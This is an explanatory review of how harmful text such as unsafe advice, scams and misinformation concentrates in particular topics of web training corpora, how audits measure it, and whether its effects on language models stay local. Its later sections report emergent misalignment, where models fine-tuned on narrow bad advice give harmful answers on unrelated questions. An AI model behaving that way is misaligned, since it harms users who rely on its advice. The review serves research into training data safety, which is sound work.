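# Harmful Content Concentrated in Particular Topics and Languages of Web Training Data, and Its Effects on Language Models

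## What is a pocket of harmful content, and when is its effect local?

A pocket is a topic, community, group of websites or language in which the share of harmful text is far above the average for the web. Large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. Harmful text, such as dangerous advice, scams, falsehoods and propaganda, is a small part of the web as a whole, but it makes up much of the text on some topics and in some communities and languages.

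A model that trains on a pocket of harmful content might behave worse on that one subject, on many subjects, or on none. To tell which has happened, researchers need to know something about how web text reaches a model, and they need to measure its behavior in a way that most safety tests do not.

### From web pages to training text

A web corpus is a large collection of text taken from web pages and used to train language models. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by software that visits them. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, website addresses) within two weeks.

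Corpus builders pool many such crawls and then discard most of the material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and extracted the readable text from the page code. They then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult websites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. Finally, they ran a small language classifier on the remaining pages and kept only those it labeled English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

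The language step matters for everyone who does not write in English. *FineWeb2* (2025) ran a similar classifier over Common Crawl text and identified about 40% of documents as English. All other languages share the remaining 60%, so some have very little text.

The Olmo team next removed duplicates, starting with exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents. They then removed near-copies that differed only in details such as a header or footer, followed by long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents. A second classifier scored each page's quality by how closely it resembled a set of good examples, mostly questions with helpful answers and chatbot conversations. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each and sampled these 480 groups at different rates. In one example they give, the worst 40% of a topic is dropped and the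 best 5% is included seven times. Web pages made up 76% of the final training text, and academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true or its advice is safe. The blocklist blocks known bad addresses, and the quality score favours text that looks like a helpful answer, so a fluent guide to a dangerous method could score well.

Builders also know less about their corpora than one might infer from the counts. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out that leading corpora drawn from Common Crawl came with no summary of their contents, and it introduces the 24 topics that the Olmo team later used. It also shows that quality filters change the mix of topics. For one widely used filter, reproducing only the change in the mix of topics and page formats, without judging individual pages, kept up to 84% of the gain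 in test scores. A filter of this kind can therefore shrink or enlarge a pocket without anyone intending it.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Training has two main parts. Pretraining, the first and by far the larger, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets a little better at predicting each next token in the corpus. A token is a word or part of a word. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two much shorter stages on selected text and on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives in a plausible way, whether the continuation is good or bad advice.

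Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The Olmo team used demonstrations of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Pretraining the larger Olmo model, including its two shorter stages, took about 47 days, and fine-tuning took about nine.

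Harmful web text can also reach a user without the model being trained on it. Many chatbots search the web and use the results to answer a question, which is known as retrieval. A scam page found this way affects that answer but doesn't change the model.

Harmful content can reach a model through pretraining, fine-tuning or search results, and evidence about one route does not carry over to another. A few thousand bad examples can make up an entire fine-tuning set, but in pretraining they would be mixed with billions of other documents. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a search result may never have learned that claim from its training data.

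### Toxic text and topical text

Harmful text takes several forms. Unsafe advice leads people who follow it to injury or loss, even if the writer meant well. Scams use deception to get money or personal data. Misinformation presents falsehoods as fact. Ideological content, such as extremist recruiting and state propaganda, promotes a political or religious cause.

A page about any of these is not necessarily an example of it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates toxic text, which promotes or enables a harm, from topical text, which reports on it, studies it or warns against it. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while an IBM page explaining ethical hacking is topical. An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat is also topical, even though it has to repeat the belief. When two experts independently labelled a test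 set of 491 pages, their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the distinction is usable but not sharp.

Automatic filters have more trouble distinguishing people who spread harmful content from people who quote it to rebut it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) concerns classifiers that make this mistake with hate speech and false claims. If a count of harmful content includes such errors, some of the pockets it identifies will be places where people are mostly arguing against the harm.

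Unsafe advice poses the opposite problem, because Mendu and colleagues sort pages largely by intent, and bad advice often comes from people with good intentions. For example, the bacterium that causes botulism, a potentially fatal paralysis, can grow in home-canned salsa that has too little acid. Savoie and Perry (2019), in *Adherence of Food Blog Salsa Recipes to Home Canning Guidelines*, checked 56 recipes from 43 food blogs and found that 51 (91%) had too little acid by the standard they chose. That standard was somewhat high, at 2.33 tablespoons of lemon juice per cup of peppers and onions, while one official recipe uses 1.9. But the blog recipes averaged 0.94, less than half of either figure.

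A filter would flag very little on those blogs, because where the safety guidance fell short, the writers had usually left it out rather than stated it wrongly. The sample came from a search engine and included only active blogs with a social media following, so the 91% describes what a home cook was likely to find. The share in a training corpus, which would also contain official recipes, could be quite different.

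### Local share

The local share of harmful text is the number of harmful documents on a topic divided by all documents on that topic. It can differ greatly from the share in the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents holds 20,000 about one hobby, and 4,000 of those give dangerous advice. Those 4,000 are 20% of the documents about the hobby but only 0.0004% of the corpus.

Share of the corpus: 4,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0004%

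Local share: 4,000 / 20,000 = 20%

Both figures are correct. The first is tiny because pages about the hobby make up only 0.002% of the corpus. The second is more relevant to how a model answers questions about the hobby, since one in five of the pages it learned from on that subject was dangerous. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1 to 4.1% of the text in web corpora is toxic, so the hobby's rate would be roughly five to ten times the average.

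Random sampling is a poor way to find such a pocket. An auditor who read 1,000 random documents would probably find none about the hobby. A random sample of a million would contain about 20, four of them dangerous, but nothing would show that those four were related unless someone was already looking for the hobby.

A local share can depend heavily on how broadly the topic is defined and on the pipeline stage at which pages are counted. The 24 topics of Wettig and colleagues include "Home & Hobbies". If that topic covered 50 million documents, the same 4,000 dangerous pages would make up only 0.008% of it, and the pocket would be hard to notice. Now suppose a quality filter removes 12,000 of the 16,000 sound pages, because they are short forum posts, but only 1,000 of the dangerous ones, because they are long and well written. The corpus then holds fewer dangerous pages, but their local share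 has risen from 20% to 43%. If the builders also repeat the best-scoring pages several times, each page should be counted as many times as it appears in training.

### Localised effect, spillover or no effect

A high local share of harmful text may or may not change a model's behaviour. A localised effect is a change that is larger on the topic or in the language of the harmful text than elsewhere. Spillover is a change on other topics or in other languages.

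A pocket of harmful content may have no effect on what a model learns. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested how adding or removing pretraining documents about particular facts changed what the model learned. Adding documents generally helped the model learn a fact and removing them generally hindered it, but adding them did not guarantee that the model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. These experiments used ordinary facts, but there is no obvious reason why dangerous advice would have a more reliable effect.

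If one model does worse on the hobby than on other subjects, the pocket isn't necessarily the cause, because models are uneven across subjects to begin with. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in ten areas with a tool from his own company. The average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The difficulty of the questions or the fine-tuning can produce gaps of that size without any pocket.

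So the comparison needs a second model, trained in the same way but without the harmful text. The measure is then the change on the target topic minus the change on other topics, each against that second model:

localised effect = (H_target − C_target) − (H_other − C_other)

Here H is the rate of harmful answers from the model trained with the harmful text, and C is the rate from the comparison model. Suppose the comparison model gives harmful answers to 1% of questions on every subject. Some invented results, in percentage points:

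| Outcome | Change on the hobby | Change on other topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised effect only | +19 | 0 | 19 |
| Localised effect with spillover | +19 | +5 | 14 |
| Spillover of equal size everywhere | +19 | +19 | 0 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same difference, although one describes a badly damaged model and the other an unharmed one. Researchers therefore have to report both changes as well as the difference between them.

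Economists call this form of comparison difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to measure how well a model memorises a passage. They took the change in the model's ability to predict the passage after training on it, and subtracted the change over the same period for passages it never trained on. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the training in question. If spillover reaches the other topics used as a control, they are not unaffected in the way that untrained passages are in memorisation research, so the difference alone can understate the total harm.

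Removing 4,000 dangerous pages about the hobby also leaves the comparison model with a fifth less text on it, so some of the change might reflect lost knowledge. Replacing them with 4,000 sound pages avoids this, but the experiment then compares bad advice with good advice, which is a slightly different question. The result also depends on which other topics the experimenter tests. If bad canning advice also worsens a model's answers on pickling but not on tax law, an experimenter who tests only tax law will report a purely local effect. Testing topics at several distances from the target better shows how far the effect spreads.

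### Why an average safety score can miss it

Developers often sum up a safety test in one number. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, five on each of 200 topics. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 20% on one topic and stays at 1% on the rest, the average rises by 19 / 200, or about 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone shifts the average by about 0.3 points from one set of prompts to another, so nobody would notice the change.

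The score for the single topic is not much help when it is based on only five prompts. If the true rate of harmful answers is 20%, all five answers will be harmless about one time in three. A hundred prompts on the hobby would reveal the problem, with around 20 harmful answers compared with one from the comparison model, but someone would have to suspect the hobby before running that test.

Real tests have the same difficulty in milder form. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, has 440 basic prompts over 44 topics, or ten for each. The same rise on one of its topics would move the average by about 0.4 points. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a test built around risks to teenagers, the overall score hid individual cases where even the leading models scored below zero. Finer topics are not always enough either. *Conditional misalignment*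 (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can pass standard tests and fail only when a prompt resembles their bad training examples.

Some pockets fall outside what a test counts as harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry-wide safety test with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, which is enough to measure a category as a whole. The test includes fraud and scams under nonviolent crimes, but its advice category covers only financial, medical, legal and electoral matters. The people who label answers in that category check whether the advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is correct. A salsa recipe with half the necessary acid would probably not count as advice in any of those four fields. If it did, it would normally pass as long as it ended by suggesting that the reader consult a professional.

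## How much harmful text is in web corpora, and in which topics?

Audits of English web corpora typically find that a few per cent of pages are harmful, though the figure depends on the definition of harm and the tool used to detect it. Auditors usually break the figure down by type of harm, such as hate speech or pornography, and hardly ever by topic. Their results give a rough idea of how much toxic text a corpus contains, but not of how much of the text about a given topic, such as cryptocurrency, is toxic.

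### Early audits

The first audits relied heavily on keywords. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched for hate speech and sexual content in 1% of the files in a Common Crawl archive, about 81 gigabytes of text. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of web image collections, reports their hate speech estimate as 4.02 to 5.24%. The estimate rose to 17.78% when a single listed phrase was enough to count. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, cite the same audit as finding that about 2% of pages were sexually explicit.

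Also in 2021, Dodge and colleagues documented C4, a widely used corpus made by cleaning Common Crawl text. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) extended that work to ten corpora. Depending on the corpus, a trained classifier found toxic language in 1 to 16.5% of documents, and a search for terms from a taxonomy of toxic language found it in 0.01 to 16.6%. The results differed most for C4, where the classifier flagged 5.75% of documents and the term search flagged 0.01%. C4's builders had already removed pages that contained words on a blocklist, which probably explains why the term search found almost nothing.

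Elazar and colleagues also found spam in C4 when they checked document lengths. Unusually many documents had exactly the same length, and some of these contained the same keywords in different orders, probably written for search engines. Each page was unique, so a search for exact duplicates would have missed them.

### Three million pages sorted by harm

Mendu and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, give a much finer breakdown. They took 1 million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer and larger filtered corpus. They then wrote a detailed prompt that asked OpenAI's GPT-4o model to label every page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms:

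- Hate and violence, including harassment and support for terrorism.
- Ideological harm, which covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalisation.
- Sexual content.
- Illegal activities, such as fraud, hacking and smuggling.
- Self-inflicted harm, which covers suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse.

The results, as percentages of all pages in each sample:

| Harm | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, topical | FineWeb, topical |
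|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

The toxic columns add up to slightly more than their totals, presumably because some pages involve several harms.

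Sexual content makes up over half of the toxic pages in raw Common Crawl and accounts for most of the difference between the corpora. FineWeb has much less of it than Common Crawl, so its total share of toxic pages is slightly lower. But the other four harms together come to about 2.1% in Common Crawl, 1.9% in C4 and 3.4% in FineWeb. FineWeb has a larger share of nearly all of them than Common Crawl, including at least twice the share of toxic ideological content.

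Some of these harms are concentrated in a few subjects. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm. Among toxic pages on illegal activities, 47% concern smuggling and 33% hacking. Misinformation and bias make up 46% of toxic ideological pages.

These percentages show which subjects toxic pages cover, not what share of the pages on each subject is toxic. Because people write so much about dieting, it could dominate the self-harm category even if almost every page about dieting were harmless.

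### Why FineWeb has more self-harm content than the raw crawl

Toxic self-harm pages are more common in FineWeb (1.6%) than in unfiltered text (0.9%). As in the earlier hobby example, a filter can remove some harmful pages and still raise their share of the remaining text. For the share to rise from 0.9% to 1.6%, toxic self-harm pages would have to pass the filter about 1.8 times as often as the average page.

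Mendu and colleagues found that C4 and FineWeb have more pages about news, health, law and society than Common Crawl, and fewer shopping pages. They use this shift to explain why the filtered corpora contain so much topical text, but they don't explain the rise in toxic self-harm pages, which the same shift could also have caused. An article recommending a dangerous diet can look much like an ordinary health article, and a keyword list aimed at hate and sex would be unlikely to block it. One of their examples of a toxic page is an article about vomiting quickly and quietly, on a website whose name suggests it is about soundproofing.

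A general shift towards health pages can't be the full explanation, because C4 also has more health pages than the raw crawl, but only 0.4% of its pages are toxic for self-harm. FineWeb's particular filters may matter, as may the age of the pages, since C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019 and FineWeb pools many crawls. Separating these causes would require labelling the same pages before and after each filter.

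Part of the gap could also come from labelling errors, because the GPT-4o prompt was least precise on self-harm.

### How labelling errors limit the figures

Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on the 491 pages that their experts had labelled. Its precision for toxic pages was 0.87, which means that 87% of the pages it called toxic really were, according to the experts. Its recall was 0.79, so it found 79% of the toxic pages. It did worse on most of the individual harms:

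| Harm | Toxic pages in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The prompt missed 43% of toxic ideological pages, so misinformation and propaganda may well be more common than the 0.2 to 0.6% in the audit. In the hate category, it had trouble classifying news reports that repeat hateful statements without endorsing them.

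The test had only 12 toxic pages on self-harm. The rates in the table correspond to roughly ten pages caught, two missed and seven false alarms. With so few pages, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.78. False alarms most likely come from topical pages, and FineWeb has about three times as many topical self-harm pages as the raw crawl. If all seven came from the 38 topical self-harm pages in the test, the same error rate would explain about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point gap between the two corpora. Most of the gap would remain, but this is a rough estimate from very few pages.

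There is a more general difficulty with applying these test results to the web. The number of pages a classifier flags depends on how many toxic pages it finds and how many harmless pages it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

About 96% of web pages are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. In Common Crawl the prompt flagged 4.1% of pages. With a recall of 0.79, several true shares would fit that figure:

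| False alarms among harmless pages | True share of toxic pages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 2.7% |

The test set can't show which row is right, because it is very different from a random sample. A broader prompt was first used to narrow a million pages to about 50,000 that might involve a harm. The team drew most of the test pages from these, balanced them across subjects, and added some unrelated pages. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, and many others were borderline. Ordinary web pages should produce fewer false alarms, but the team did not measure how many fewer.

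The choice of labelling model matters even more. Mendu and colleagues gave the same prompt to three other models, and recall fell to 0.55 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. They had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence of how well the other models could perform. But an auditor who had used one of them without checking its recall would have reported much less harmful text.

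Other models make the opposite error and rate harmless pages as unsafe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored FineWeb pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and tried several small models for the job. The team found that Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to a page about home-made robotic sunglasses, with self-harm and radiation as the reasons. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for young children, with illegal activity as the reason.

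Their scoring rules come closer than Mendu's categories to covering bad advice. Mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and detailed advice in those fields that could lead to harm scores 4. However, the team wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible, so their final score is the higher of two classifiers' scores. That is sensible for a filter, but in an audit it would exaggerate the amount of harmful text.

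### What base models do with harmful openings

Mendu and colleagues also built HAVOC, a test of how often base models continue a passage in a harmful way. It has 10,376 openings from the pages in their audit. They made each opening by using one prompt to extract a passage related to a harm and another to cut it at the point most likely to lead to a toxic continuation. They then had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families write 200 more tokens, and used the labelling prompt to judge the results.

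On average, 26.7% of the results were toxic. The rate was 9.6% for safe openings, 12.3% for safe and topical openings combined, and 76.2% for toxic openings.

The overall rate therefore depends on what share of the test's openings are toxic. The published rates imply that about 23% were. With no toxic openings, the same models would have scored around 12%.

The 76.2% figure also needs careful interpretation because the team labelled toxic openings together with their continuations, so the result could be labelled toxic even if the model wrote something harmless. The rates for safe and topical openings are more informative, since the toxic material there had to come from the model. Excluding toxic openings, toxic results were most common for self-inflicted harm (14.8%) and ideological harm (13.7%), and least common for hate and violence (7.3%).

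HAVOC shows that these base models often produce harmful text, but it can't show that harmful pages in their training data caused it. None of the six had a counterpart trained in the same way on cleaner text. A base model trained on little toxic text might also continue a conspiracy theory as a conspiracy theory, because that is the plausible continuation. The openings came from widely used corpora, so a model might have seen some of the pages in training and partly memorized what came next. Mendu and colleagues list training on filtered data as future work. Without that comparison, HAVOC provides little evidence on whether the 1.6% of self-harm pages in FineWeb affects models, or whether any effect would be limited to questions about dieting and suicide.

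### Sorting the web by topic and format

To find pockets of harmful content, auditors also need to know what pages are about. WebOrganizer, a tool built by Wettig and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to sort a training corpus by subject. It assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Formats, such as news article, tutorial or product page, reflect a page's style, purpose and origin. A forum thread about a diet and a medical journal article might both have the topic "Health", but the thread's format would be "Comment Section" and the article's would be "Academic Writing".

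The team defined the categories, used a large language model (Llama 3.1 405B) to sort sample pages, and revised the definitions where it had difficulty. For instance, they merged discussion forums with comment sections because models had trouble distinguishing them. Labelling a whole corpus with such a large model would have taken too much compute, so they trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels, one for topic and one for format. They trained the classifiers first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labelled by the large one.

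On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small classifiers agreed with it 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format. These figures exclude the more ambiguous pages, which were 14% of the total for topic and 21% for format. They also measure only agreement with the large model, so if it consistently misclassified a subject, the small classifiers would probably do the same.

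Wettig and colleagues then sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. Some of the categories most relevant to bad advice and online communities are quite large:

| Category | Type | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Finance & Business | Topic | 7.5% |
| Sports & Fitness | Topic | 7.3% |
| Health | Topic | 6.5% |
| Home & Hobbies | Topic | 5.9% |
| Food & Dining | Topic | 3.6% |
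| Personal Blog | Format | 22.9% |
| Comment Section, including forums | Format | 8.3% |
| Tutorial | Format | 3.6% |

A model trained on this corpus would get nearly a third of its text from personal blogs, comment sections and forums, where there is often no editor to check the advice.

The proportions change considerably with the quality filter. FineWeb-Edu, which selects pages for educational value, reduced the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4% and raised the share of health pages from 6.5% to 14.3%. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. It raised the share of comment sections to 12.4%. Two developers who start from the same crawl can therefore end up with a nearly threefold difference in the share of comment sections.

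Topic and format were nearly independent in this corpus, so multiplying their shares gives roughly the share of text that combines the two. Comment sections and forums about health would make up about 0.5% of the corpus (6.5% × 8.3%), or around a billion tokens. The estimate for sports and fitness is similar. That much text could include a lot of bad advice, but WebOrganizer doesn't label harm, so its categories don't distinguish between a support group for people recovering from an eating disorder and a group that encourages eating disorders.

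### The missing breakdown of harm by topic

None of these audits reports how common harmful text is within each topic, website or format, so they give no rates for health forums, personal finance, cryptocurrency, firearms, extreme sports or diet communities. Mendu and colleagues labelled pages for harm and also ran a subject classifier over the three corpora, but they report the two sets of results separately.

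Without that breakdown, the known totals allow a very wide range of shares within a topic. If FineWeb's toxic self-harm pages were spread evenly over all topics, they would make up 1.6% of health pages. If they were all health pages, and health made up 6.5% of FineWeb as it does in Wettig's corpus, they would make up about 25% of health pages. The real figure is probably between the two, but the published numbers can't narrow it further.

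The other evidence about particular topics and communities is indirect. *Multimodal datasets* describes an audit of a billion web addresses in Common Crawl, in which Matic and colleagues found that 155 million dealt with subjects that European privacy law treats as sensitive, such as health, religion and political opinions. A page about any of these may be harmless. Maini and colleagues took 3,000 examples of unsafe text from the anonymous forum 4chan to train one of their classifiers, because ordinary FineWeb pages supplied too few. This suggests that toxic text is easy to find on 4chan, but the team picked the examples for being unsafe, so they don't show what share of the forum's text is toxic.

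Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of an education-filtered version of FineWeb for "vaccines cause autism". Judging by the short extracts from the nine top results they list, only about two promote the claim. Most of the others rebut it or report on court cases about it. These pages were the best matches for the search, so they can't show how common the misinformation is, but they suggest that counting pages that contain the phrase would greatly overstate it.

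The clearest evidence that harmful or unwanted text can be heavily concentrated comes from a comparison of 11 Chinese corpora. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the share of text linked to pornography, gambling and other spam ranges from 0.5% to 83% across these corpora. These figures are not comparable with those for English, because the researchers counted Chinese words and phrases rather than pages and included categories such as online games and video.

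The data for a breakdown by topic may already exist. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents for 18 properties, and published the labels for over 3 billion documents in English and other European languages. The properties include a five-level safety rating, 37 business sectors and 18 types of content, one of which covers forum threads and other conversations. Anyone could use these labels to calculate how often documents about healthcare or financial services are unsafe, and whether forum threads are less safe than articles. The paper's analyses instead compare the quality and content of different sources, quality tiers and languages.

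Such a calculation would still miss many concentrations of harmful text. The sectors include gambling but have no category for firearms, cryptocurrency or sport, so a researcher would have to find those documents through the one-sentence summaries that come with the labels. The labels' accuracy is also uncertain, because Idahl and colleagues checked them against another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than human judgements. If both models failed to recognise bad advice about free diving or home-made ammunition, they would agree, and the table would show those subjects as safe.

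## Why would a model learn something that holds only in one topic?

Because a language model predicts each token from the text before it, text about a hobby mostly affects what the model writes about that hobby, even if the hobby is a tiny part of the corpus. But what the model learns can spread to other topics, because different topics share some of the model's internal parts and training tends to favour simple rules that apply everywhere. Whether a harmful behaviour stays within one topic depends a lot on what else the model trains on.

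### Prediction depends on context

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is higher when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Suppose a fraction q of the documents that begin in a certain way continue with dangerous advice, and the rest continue with safe advice. If the model gives the dangerous continuation a probability of p, its average loss on these documents is:

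loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = q. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the documents about a hobby were dangerous, a model that recognised the hobby and fitted the text perfectly would give dangerous advice about 20% of the time. Documents about other topics don't enter the formula.

Real models only approximate this. Their training data may contain too few documents on a subject for them to learn it, and later fine-tuning changes how they answer. The context includes wording and layout as well as subject, so a prompt written like a forum post makes forum-style continuations more likely.

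In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions to test how they handle contradictory text. In one version, the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models showed no real preference for the right one. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the models favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong.

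The models were somewhat less likely to reproduce inconsistent errors. When each wrong solution contained a random mistake, the largest model in the main experiment assigned 59% of the probability to the right answer, compared with the 50% expected from matching the frequencies of right and wrong solutions. A myth that a whole community repeats in the same form may therefore be harder for a model to discount than unrelated mistakes. One false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception and lost slightly to the right answer. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and mathematics is much tidier than web text.

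### Shared features and simple rules

If a model used entirely separate parts for each topic, harmful text on one topic could not affect the others. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for shared parts. They scored each of a model's parameters (its internal numbers) by how much it helped to produce harmful answers, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero, sparing those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Setting at most about one parameter in 100,000 to zero sharply reduced harmful answers. The parameters they identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

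The second experiment by Orgad and colleagues is closer to the problem of harmful content concentrated in particular topics. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When they removed a small set of parameters before this fine-tuning, the models still learned the narrow bad advice but gave fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Removing parameters identified from one subject often reduced the spread of misalignment from another.

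This is good evidence that the spread happens partly through shared parameters. But all of it comes from fine-tuning models that had already been through safety training. In base models, the parameters behind harmful answers were harder to separate from those behind ordinary skills, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

A habit could also spread beyond one topic because the general rule is simpler. "Give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice, but only about this hobby". One way to formalise this preference is to assume that the learner minimises the length of the rule's description plus the length of the data when encoded using the rule's predictions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts that a learner will adopt the more complex rule only when it has enough data for the better predictions to offset the extra length. For example, if the restriction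 takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per document, it takes 10,000 documents to offset the longer description.

A pretraining corpus has billions of documents on other subjects. A model that expected bad advice in all of them would predict them poorly, so learning to expect it only about the hobby should soon improve the model's predictions. A fine-tuning set that contains only bad advice about the hobby has no documents on other subjects, so learning this restriction would not improve predictions on that set.

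The evidence for this account is mixed. Krestnikov expected models to discount a false rule more heavily the longer its description was, and tested this by varying the number of constants in the rule from 1 to 64. The right answer's share of the probability did not rise with the number of constants, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

### Narrow and general solutions

A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, or a general one, giving bad advice or behaving badly on any subject. Both fit the training examples equally well, so the quality of fit can't explain why models so often learn the general one.

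Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. Broadly, an efficient solution fits the examples with a small change to the model, and a stable one still works if the model is slightly disturbed. The narrow solution is probably harder to reach because it must produce the bad advice on one subject and also withhold it on every other, and nothing in the training data rewards withholding it.

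Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also tested whether a different training schedule would produce a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for runs that learned the advice at least as well as others but behaved better on general questions, and found no meaningful difference. This makes it less likely that the spread is due to one particular training recipe, although they tried only one dataset this way. They also didn't add ordinary text on other subjects, which a pretraining corpus would contain.

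### Learning which sources to rely on

A model could also associate harmful content with its source. If one forum is often wrong and an encyclopedia is usually right, recognising the source helps the model predict the text from each. That might affect which claims the model uses when answering questions.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with artificial sources. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

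1. The model saw statements that a nonsense name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, along with questions and answers about "xyz". Each statement began with one of two random strings, or tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second always contradicted them.
2. The model saw statements about new nonsense names, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

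The researchers then asked the model about the new names. It did better on those it had learned from statements with the reliable tag, even though it had become equally good at predicting both sets of statements. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions.

In a variation where the tags were right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on false statements from the usually reliable source than on true statements from the usually unreliable one. This suggests mistakes on otherwise trustworthy websites could be especially influential. The food blogs with unsafe salsa recipes may be an example, if their other recipes are sound.

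Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A training step on a reliable statement changes the model in much the same direction as a step on the matching questions, so learning the statement also improves the answers. But when asked directly whom a nonsense name stood for, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

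Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), studied how much a model learns rather than which claims it uses. They trained models on text that was one-eighth useful biographies of invented people, each seen 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of so many people that the model rarely saw the same one twice. The junk cut how many useful facts the model could store per parameter by up to a factor of 20. Starting each useful biography with a special token, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

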